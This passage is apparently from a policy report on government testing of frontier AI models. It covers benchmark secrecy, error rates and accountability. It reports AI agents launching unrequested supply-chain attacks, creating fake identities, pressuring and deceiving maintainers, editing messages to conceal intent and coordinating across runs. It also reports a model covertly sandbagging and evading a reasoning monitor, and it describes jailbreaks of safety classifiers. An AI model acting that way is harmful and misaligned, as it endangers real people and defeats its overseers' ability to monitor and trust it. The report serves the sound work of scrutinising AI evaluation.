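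Anthropic could not simply patch the skill behind this result as if it were a defect, because the same skill helps a company find holes in its own network. A developer can instead restrict who gets the model, strengthen the filters or warn defenders. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models, but nobody seems to have publicly attributed that decision to the government's tests.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

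UK AISI built a test for GPT-6 Astra based on recent cases in which AI agents had attacked real open-source projects. The test gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet by writing all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

In some runs, Astra tried to get into the exercise by corrupting outside software that its target relied on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers and made useful contributions to earn their trust. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Models can often recognise a test, and UK AISI did not yet know whether Astra attacked only when it judged its targets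 to be simulated.

The two rates in the table above come from this test. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 0.4% when they ruled it out more explicitly. Companies that use such agents can therefore reduce the risk with little effort by stating exactly what is off limits.

On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI published a fuller evaluation and concluded that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The 29.2% is well over twice the rate in the system card, probably because AISI had changed the scenarios or how it counted attacks.

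OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. In one, OpenAI planted a vulnerable server beside an extremely hard hacking task and checked whether the model would attack the server instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 59.6% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be right, since a model may leave one kind of forbidden target alone and attack another. But someone who saw only OpenAI's test would have thought the problem had nearly gone away. OpenAI's system card included UK AISI's findings on Astra's attacks, but its summary gave no rate for Sol, so readers couldn't see that Astra, the newer model, was worse.

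The institute also tested how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning. Many models write notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check these notes for signs of misconduct. UK AISI found that, without notes, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its notes in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. These abilities could make it easier for a model to hide what it is doing, but UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

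OpenAI released Astra anyway. It said it was investigating the decline in monitorability and wouldn't accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that its models behave as intended. It also added a monitoring system, based on one it already used internally, that can pause a customer's session if the agent seems to be doing something seriously wrong. OpenAI did not present this system as a response to UK AISI's test.

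The company also made Astra harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques. Government tests may have helped indirectly, because OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The company doesn't say how many of those jailbreaks came from government testers.

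### Fixes without delays, delays without published flaws

The table separates what testers found from what the developer changed and what happened to the release.

| Model or product | What testers found | What the developer changed | Effect on the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws | Fixed both within one business day | None, already released |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Several ways past them, including a universal jailbreak | Patched flaws and redesigned the safeguards | No delay reported |
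| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability to complete a 32-step network attack | No change publicly attributed to the test | No delay publicly attributed to the test |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | No universal jailbreak before launch; Amazon found a narrower one afterwards | Trained a new classifier | Offline for 18 days after launch |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Concerns that nobody has published | Resolved the concerns, according to Altman | General release 13 days after the preview |
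| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unrequested attacks in simulations; reasoning that is harder to monitor | No change publicly attributed to the test | No delay reported |

As far as anyone has reported, the fixes made in 2025 did not delay a launch. No published government finding led to the two interruptions in the summer of 2026. With GPT-5.6, officials may have found a serious problem that OpenAI fixed during the 13 days, which would be a good example of testing that changed a release. The review may also have found little and made customers wait unnecessarily.

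OpenAI was able to fix ChatGPT Agent within a day of learning about the flaws, so a delay would have added little. Astra's tendency to attack outside targets is a more serious test of the scheme, because it comes from the model itself and a filter may not catch it. No public evidence shows that the British finding changed that release.

### A test finds the least a model can do

When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less from a failure, because better tools or more time might have led to success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such results lower bounds on capability. It adds that testers can make statistical predictions about similar tasks under similar conditions, but can't be sure how far a result applies elsewhere.

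The tests of Astra show how much results can depend on the testing method. Irregular, working for OpenAI, gave the model 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's specialists let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day, and saw it break into the official version of a hardened browser. The comparison isn't exact because the targets were different, but a government that had only Irregular's result could have underestimated the risk.

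AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when it raised the usual limits on how much computing they could use in a test. Raising the limits also changed how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. An attacker with a large budget may therefore get a model to complete harder tasks than it did in testing.

A model might also hide an ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it hides abilities on its own, but it does make a low score less reassuring to testers.

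The version testers examine may not be the one customers use. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra, and UK AISI used a version without the cyber filters that protect the public product. Filters usually make the released product safer than the tested one, but new uses can add risk. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day has more chances to do something rare and harmful than a chatbot that answers one question. By the end of the year, OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI. The tests of September's model give only partial reassurance about its successor.

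### When the test itself does damage

Testing for dangerous capabilities requires running dangerous agents, and in July 2026 UK AISI lost control of some of its agents. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had turned off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

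In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The runs therefore influenced each other, so the usual formula for repeated runs would not apply.

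The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. A human maintainer had refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

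The institute had made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable without going outside it. The institute had not told the agents to keep away from real people, and no system monitored the evaluation as it ran. These errors only partly explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

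AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought these lessons were good, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Despite the pause, AISI tested Astra before its September launch, using the simulated internet. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. That month it was again testing the latest models, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

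OpenAI had a more serious accident the same month, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own cyber evaluations. In response, OpenAI put strict controls on its training and evaluations. Soon afterwards it concluded that Astra might reach its Critical level of cyber capability, so it added monitoring of all Astra models that use tools and new behaviour tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. No developer has publicly traced changes this large to a government test in 2026.

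The July incidents could support arguments both for and against government testing. They revealed behaviour nobody had expected, which is what such tests are meant to do. They also showed that a government laboratory can endanger the public when it removes a model's safeguards. An American tester that accepts a covered model takes on the same risk. AISI chose to report the incidents, but the public text of EO 14409 doesn't require an American tester to report an accident.

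### How much voluntary access explains

Almost everything the public knows about government tests of unreleased closed models comes from voluntary access. Without the developer's help, neither institute could have switched off a company's filters, read its monitor's reasoning or tested a version nobody else had. The 2025 fixes required engineers on both sides to exchange details that a company would not normally give a regulator. These cases are good evidence that voluntary testing can find flaws and get them fixed.

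The results above are weaker evidence about EO 14409. Those that both a developer and a government tester have described all came from agreements with CAISI or UK AISI, and nobody has identified any of the tests behind them as part of the new framework. Much of the evidence on Astra's cyber ability came from OpenAI and from Irregular, a private firm. UK AISI, which works for another government, contributed the finding least welcome to the developer.

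The published cases are also a small selection. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The two institutes published detailed joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and AISI has published more since then. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that, at an earlier stage, AISI had evaluated 22 models but published only two detailed evaluations. Its testers had made 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable, but the results were anonymous, so a customer could not tell which developer had done worst or whether that developer had fixed anything.

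Without the missing results, the public cannot work out how often testing succeeds. Suppose CAISI found serious flaws in 10 of its 40 evaluations and developers fixed nine of them. That would be an excellent record. If it found serious flaws in 30 and developers fixed the same nine, the record would be poor, but the public would see the same few success stories. To distinguish the two cases, the government would need to publish only three totals: how many models it tested, how many had serious flaws, and how many of those flaws the developer fixed before release. These totals would not reveal any task or threshold from the classified benchmark.

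## How a secret benchmark affects the accuracy of the result

A benchmark's owner can separately publish or keep secret its tasks, scoring method, threshold and result. Hiding the tasks can make a score more accurate, because a model that has already seen a task may pass it from memory. Hiding the other parts does less for accuracy and makes mistakes harder to find.

| Part | Main reason to hide it | Mistakes that become harder to find |
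| --- | --- | --- |
| Test items | Keeps answers out of training data and techniques away from attackers | Tasks that are impossible, ambiguous or wrongly marked |
| Scoring method | Makes it harder to tune a model to the rules | Too few attempts, poor tools, too little computing |
| Threshold | Stops developers from aiming just below it | A line that doesn't match the danger |
| Result | Hides which models would help attackers most | Scores that conflict with what the developer has measured |

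The White House order presumably classifies the first three parts and leaves the sharing of results to the agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* expects participating companies to learn their models' scores, but points out that a model's own developers may not if they lack a security clearance.

### Why the tasks should stay unpublished

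Published tasks tend to end up in the text that developers train their models on, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination in a popular test of 500 programming tasks, all taken from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. Google's model did this for one task after GPT-5 gave it little more than the task's identification number.

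Some of this information helped the models pass. In one task, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that wasn't in the instructions. GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass tasks that had been in their training data, though it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

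A leak of this kind would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Deliberately training a model to stay below the threshold would have the opposite effect and could leave most of its wider hacking ability intact.

A realistic cyber task can also teach someone how to break into a system. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* warns that detailed offensive benchmarks could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own AI systems. Tech Policy Press notes that the tasks might also show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the NSA based a task on an unpatched software flaw, publishing the task would put everyone who used that software at risk.

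These are good reasons to keep the tasks unpublished, but only the danger from attackers calls for classification. To prevent contamination, the owner only has to keep the tasks away from developers and off the internet. Even classified tasks could reach a developer if the government tests the model on the developer's servers, because the developer could record them there. To avoid contamination, the NSA would have to run the model on its own machines or keep writing new tasks.

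Testers can compare scores on exposed and withheld tasks to check whether knowledge of the tasks has affected the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has many of the problems and answers, while Epoch withholds the rest. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the exposed problems in the three easier tiers and 42% of the withheld ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the exposed problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, so there was no good evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems it held.

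### How often expert-made tests are wrong

FrontierMath also shows that a test's developers can badly underestimate its errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and Epoch AI estimated at the original release that 7% had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious assumption. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

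The final figure was higher still, at 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12 on 12 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). This suggests that the errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by an AI consultancy, puts GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. Those figures come from different reports and have wide margins of error, so the corrections may not explain the whole rise.

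Almost all of these problems were private, and the owner still found the errors. The NSA could review its tasks the same way, using cleared staff and an AI model on a secure network. But customers and developers know about FrontierMath's errors because Epoch published them. If the NSA found that two fifths of its tasks were faulty, it wouldn't have to tell the developers whose models it had already judged.

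Programming tests have similar problems. OpenAI tried to make SWE-bench Verified reliable by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping the best 500. It later chose 138 of these that its o3 model often failed and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

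OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious faults in that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

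Some hidden tests lowered scores by rejecting correct programs that didn't use a particular name, while others raised scores by accepting incomplete programs. The best score on the 731 tasks was 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Copying could explain how a model passed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

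Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders find errors, but it doesn't make the owner fix them. OpenAI wasn't the only one to audit these tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's audit of the full set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

None of these percentages estimates the NSA's error rate. Success in a cyber task, such as taking control of the target machine, is often easier to measure than success in a programming task, so marking errors may be rarer. But cyber tests fail too. In July, a faulty prompt from UK AISI made a challenge appear unsolvable. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified benchmark has few errors or many.

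### How chance affects a model near the threshold

Even a benchmark without any faulty tasks will sometimes put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose it has 50 independent tasks, and a model counts as covered if it passes at least 60% of them, or 30 tasks. A model's true success rate is the share it would pass if testers had an endless supply of similar tasks. If that rate is 65%, the model should count as covered. The chance that it passes 29 tasks or fewer is

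P(X ≤ 29) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 29, ≈ 0.19

where X is the number of tasks it passes and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 50. The test would therefore miss this model about 19% of the time. If the rule were *more than* 60%, so that the model needed 31 passes, the figure would be 27%.

Testing on more tasks reduces the risk. The table also shows the opposite error, in which a model with a true rate of 55% reaches the threshold by luck.

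| Number of tasks | A 65% model falls below the line | A 55% model reaches the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 18.6% | 28.6% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Repeating the same tasks usually helps less than adding new ones, because repetition evens out a model's luck on individual attempts but not the luck of which tasks the testers chose, some of which may happen to suit it. Suppose the model passes half of all possible tasks 95% of the time and the other half 35% of the time, which again averages 65%. If testers give it four attempts at each of 50 tasks and use the average as its score, they will miss it about 15% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts at those 50 tasks, they would miss it about 10% of the time. Spreading the same 200 attempts over 200 different tasks would reduce that to 6%.

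*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative. If every frontier model passes 20 of the 50 tasks in the example, the verdict depends on the other 30. A benchmark can therefore become less precise as models improve, even if nobody changes it.

Faulty tasks can cause much more error than chance. Suppose 15 of the 50 tasks reject every correct answer. The 65% model now has to pass 30 of the remaining 35, and the test will miss it more than 99% of the time. Adding more tasks only makes the wrong verdict more certain if the same share of them is faulty. A model would need a true success rate of about 86% on the sound tasks to average 60% overall.

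The damage would be smaller if the NSA set the threshold by comparison with a known model. If it tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same 50 tasks and used its score as the threshold, the faults would lower both that score and the new model's. FrontierMath's rankings stayed similar after the corrections even though the scores rose, which suggests that comparisons between models can stay accurate despite many errors that would make a fixed pass mark unreliable.

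The scoring method can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In Epoch's 2025 experiment, GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's easier problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. It would fall below a 40% threshold if scored on a single run, but above it if any success in 32 runs counted. For a cyber test, counting any success may better reflect the danger, since an attacker can often try again. The score also depends on who runs the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's o3-mini, contrasts OpenAI's reported score of 32% with Epoch's 11%. Different tools and computing budgets can produce gaps like this.

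A developer that learns only that its model "isn't covered" can't tell whether the model passed 29 tasks or five, or whether it was unlucky or the tasks were faulty. Only the higher score would be a good reason to strengthen the safeguards anyway. The developer also can't point out mistakes it would easily recognise. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when Epoch AI evaluated GPT-5.2 Pro, it found that the model deserved credit for two problems the benchmark had marked wrong. Somebody has to check the rejected answers to catch such errors.

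### Secret tasks with a public method

The NSA could keep its tasks secret and still publish much of the rest of its benchmark. Epoch keeps 326 FrontierMath problems private but publishes 12 sample problems, the instructions given to models, the limits on computing, its code and a log of corrections. It also disclosed that a bug had made it run GPT-5 at a medium setting instead of high in the 2025 experiment. Readers could judge how much this mattered because Epoch gave the model's usual scores at both settings, 25% and 27%.

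A public method for the classified benchmark could include the number of tasks, the attempts allowed, the tools and computing budget, and the rule for turning attempts into a score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome they are measuring, who might cause it, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model removes. A test designed around a criminal gang needs a different threshold from one designed around a foreign intelligence service. The NSA could describe the attacker it has in mind without revealing any tasks.

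Publishing the rules would make it somewhat easier to tune a model to them. For example, a developer that knew the computing budget might try to make its model work slowly enough to run out of it. But developers already tune models to public scoring rules without knowing the tasks, and testers can guard against deliberate slowness by trying several budgets.

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has already helped produce a test of this kind. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI presented DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it and the centre announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Experts wrote the 600 questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They averaged roughly 50%, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark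 through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often identified a question as having a possible harmful use and answered it anyway.

Scale has published DualChem's size, subject and results, but its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the data are "held out" because models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale has an interest in praising this arrangement, since it sells testing services and would like to build more such benchmarks for the government. Still, DualChem shows that a government testing centre can take part in a sensitive benchmark without hiding the results. A cyber test may need tighter secrecy than a chemistry test, especially if it uses unpatched software flaws.

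Testers can also avoid leaked answers by setting tasks that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 open mathematical problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Epoch can publish them all because there are no answers to leak, although it admits that some of the problem statements may contain errors. In cybersecurity, testers can ask a model to find unknown flaws in current software and check whether its attack works, as OpenAI did with a browser. But they then have to keep the answers secret until someone patches the flaws, and it's hard to set a threshold when nobody knows how many flaws there are to find.

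### Error rates and cleared reviewers

A public method doesn't show whether the tasks are sound. FrontierMath's errors lasted from its launch in November 2024 until June 2026. The NSA could address this by publishing the share of tasks that reviewers had found faulty and an estimate of how often a model near the threshold would get the wrong verdict. Neither figure would help an attacker or a developer that wanted to cheat. Epoch AI goes further with other people's benchmarks, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed".

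An error rate is only useful if the reviewers look hard enough, and Epoch's first estimate was six times too low. The Federation of American Scientists has a proposal that could bring in reviewers who didn't write the tasks. Mingyan Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are organisations that do long-term research for the government under contract, and many of their staff can work with classified material. She names four candidates:

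- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services after an outside assessment. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and so could be reluctant to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. Separately, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes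 a federally funded laboratory at the Commerce Department, which might give reviewers a different source of funding.

Reviewing a benchmark's tasks for flaws takes a modest amount of work. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers assessed each of 286 flagged tasks, making 1,430 judgements in total. At the same rate, a benchmark of 50 tasks would require 250. The reviewers could make most of these before a developer submitted a model, so the 30-day limit need not be an obstacle. They would also need to see the answers that the benchmark had rejected, since a task can look sound until a model solves it in a way its author didn't expect.

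## Whether outsiders can check the testers and the developers

Accountability depends on who must explain a decision, who they must explain it to, and what happens to them if the explanation is poor. When a frontier model goes on sale after a government review, the developer has decided to release it, and an agency has either cleared it or said nothing.

The developer answers to several groups. Customers can read its safety report and buy elsewhere, victims can sue, and the Commerce Department can take a product off the market, as it did with Fable 5. The developer writes its own safety report, so the explanation of its decisions may be poor, but a bad decision can cost it a lot of money.

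The agency's officials answer to their superiors, and to Congress if it asks, but to almost nobody outside the government. The White House order doesn't require the agency to publish its reasons and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A hospital harmed by a model that officials had approved could sue the developer, but a claim against the government would probably fail, because federal law generally bars damages for decisions that involve policy judgement.

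An agency's silence can mean that it never tested the model, that it tested the model and found nothing, or that it found a serious problem the developer didn't fix. A bank choosing a model can't tell which of these happened.

### What the public stopped seeing in 2026

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

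Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he welcomed the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI work alongside the agency and keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. No White House reply seems to be public.

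The two CAISI reports Budd cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, were both about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI had published little about individual American models since its joint reports with the British institute in late 2024. The two institutes' results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out even after the June pause. The public therefore learned most about models that the American scheme doesn't cover. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISI, and pointed instead to the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science council.

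Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, the day it announced that the framework was complete. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, they put nine questions. They wanted to know:

- what standards the government uses to restrict a model, and under which laws
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can present technical evidence or appeal
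- how officials keep records of the changes they ask developers to make, including requests backed by the prospect of export controls

The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days and allowed a classified annex for anything that had to stay secret. They did not ask about the missing CAISI reports, which Congress began asking about that same month, according to the Associated Press. The government does not seem to have publicly answered the senators' nine questions.

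On 4 August Axios reported that the White House, which declined to comment, did not plan to release the framework.

### The government's case for withholding the framework

The official who told Axios in August that the government need not broadcast unclassified material gave no reason for withholding this document. The reasons emerged in October in Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

The group had sued four agencies on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. Protect Democracy said the case was urgent partly because GOLD EAGLE, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, depended on legal protections that Congress was debating and that were due to expire on 30 September. Later that month the two sides narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the clearinghouse terms given to AI companies, documents identifying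 the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for the scheme.

The administration then declined to produce the key documents despite the September agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, gives the most detailed account of the administration's 30 October letter. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them.

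| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal advice |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

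The government claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. The records it listed included no terms for joining the clearinghouse. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The document may have some classified passages, or an agency may have classified it afterwards. The rules allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official is involved and considers each document separately. Either way, the government now treats at least part of the framework as classified, which the order did not require.

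At least some of the text in the seven pages is probably safe to release, because the order already lists the subjects the framework must cover and officials have discussed its contents with several companies. Still, courts usually defer to the executive on classification.

The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names. It says it took them from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. A list of organisations holding a powerful unreleased model would also give spies targets. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners. The dates of the messages show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished and were still doing so in mid-September.

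### Critics on the left and right

Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, thinks the purpose of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If something goes wrong after a company installs a model, the company needs to know whether it made a mistake or the model had a flaw. Londoño argues that a secret review can't help with this and invites suspicion whatever its outcome, since people may suspect cronyism behind an approval and doubt the motives for a refusal. Testers can find a flaw and get it fixed without telling the public, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, so he goes too far in concluding that such a framework is worse than none. But his argument holds if the aim is to earn outsiders' trust.

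On 9 September, 28 organisations made a similar demand in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details published. They were also concerned that rules shared only with the largest labs could entrench those labs, and that Congress was considering AI legislation without having seen the administration's approach.

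Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worries about the government using the models as well as testing them. If a company develops a harmful capability and a government with early access uses it, she says, "we wouldn't know". The public also can't judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or see who helped shape the framework.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reported. The combination is worse than either feature alone, because customers can at least notice when a company ignores public voluntary rules, and officials can enforce binding rules even if they are secret. Under the American framework, outsiders can't see a breach, and the order gives officials no power to punish one.

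Some critics distrust this administration in particular. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites cuts to agencies, contradictory aims on AI regulation and susceptibility to outside interests. A supporter of the president may reject these criticisms and still want published rules, because the next administration will inherit the same powers.

### Would publication help attackers or silence developers?

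Attackers would learn from the techniques that got past a safeguard, which is a good reason to keep those techniques secret, as with the benchmark's tasks. It isn't a reason to hide the fact that the government tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI itself announced.

Reports of individual concerns are a harder case. If the government announced that testers had found an unresolved cyber risk in a named model, attackers would know which model to try, but customers and defenders would also learn of a risk they couldn't otherwise act on. Security researchers have a similar problem with software flaws. Many tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A government tester could do the same with weaknesses in safeguards, but less easily with a general hacking ability, which the developer can't patch.

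A second reply is that developers share more when the information stays confidential. CAISI says its agreements support information sharing, and a company might well withhold a version without safeguards from testers if it expected every weakness to be made public.

The earlier example of Birch, the invented developer with the riskier model, shows how much publicity such a company might accept. Birch gains 40 from testing, loses 25 to delays and possible leaks, and has a 40% chance of a serious finding. Without an outside threat, it takes part only if

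40 > 25 + 0.4F, so F < 37.5

where F is the cost of a serious finding, in millions of dollars. Complete confidentiality made F 30 and full publicity made it 100, so publication can add up to 7.5 before Birch stays out. Confirming that a test took place would probably cost less than that, but describing an unfixed weakness could cost more. If the government can credibly threaten a ban, as in the second half of that example, Birch accepts any F below 137.5 and would take part even with full publicity.

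Developers have also accepted some publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws that government testers found in 2025 and then described them publicly, and OpenAI included unwelcome British findings about Astra in its own safety report. It is therefore easier to defend keeping flaws confidential until they are fixed than keeping them secret permanently.

The third reply is that elected officials with access to classified information can oversee the scheme on the public's behalf. Whether that works depends on what they and the government's other watchdogs can see and do.

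### Who can look behind the secrecy

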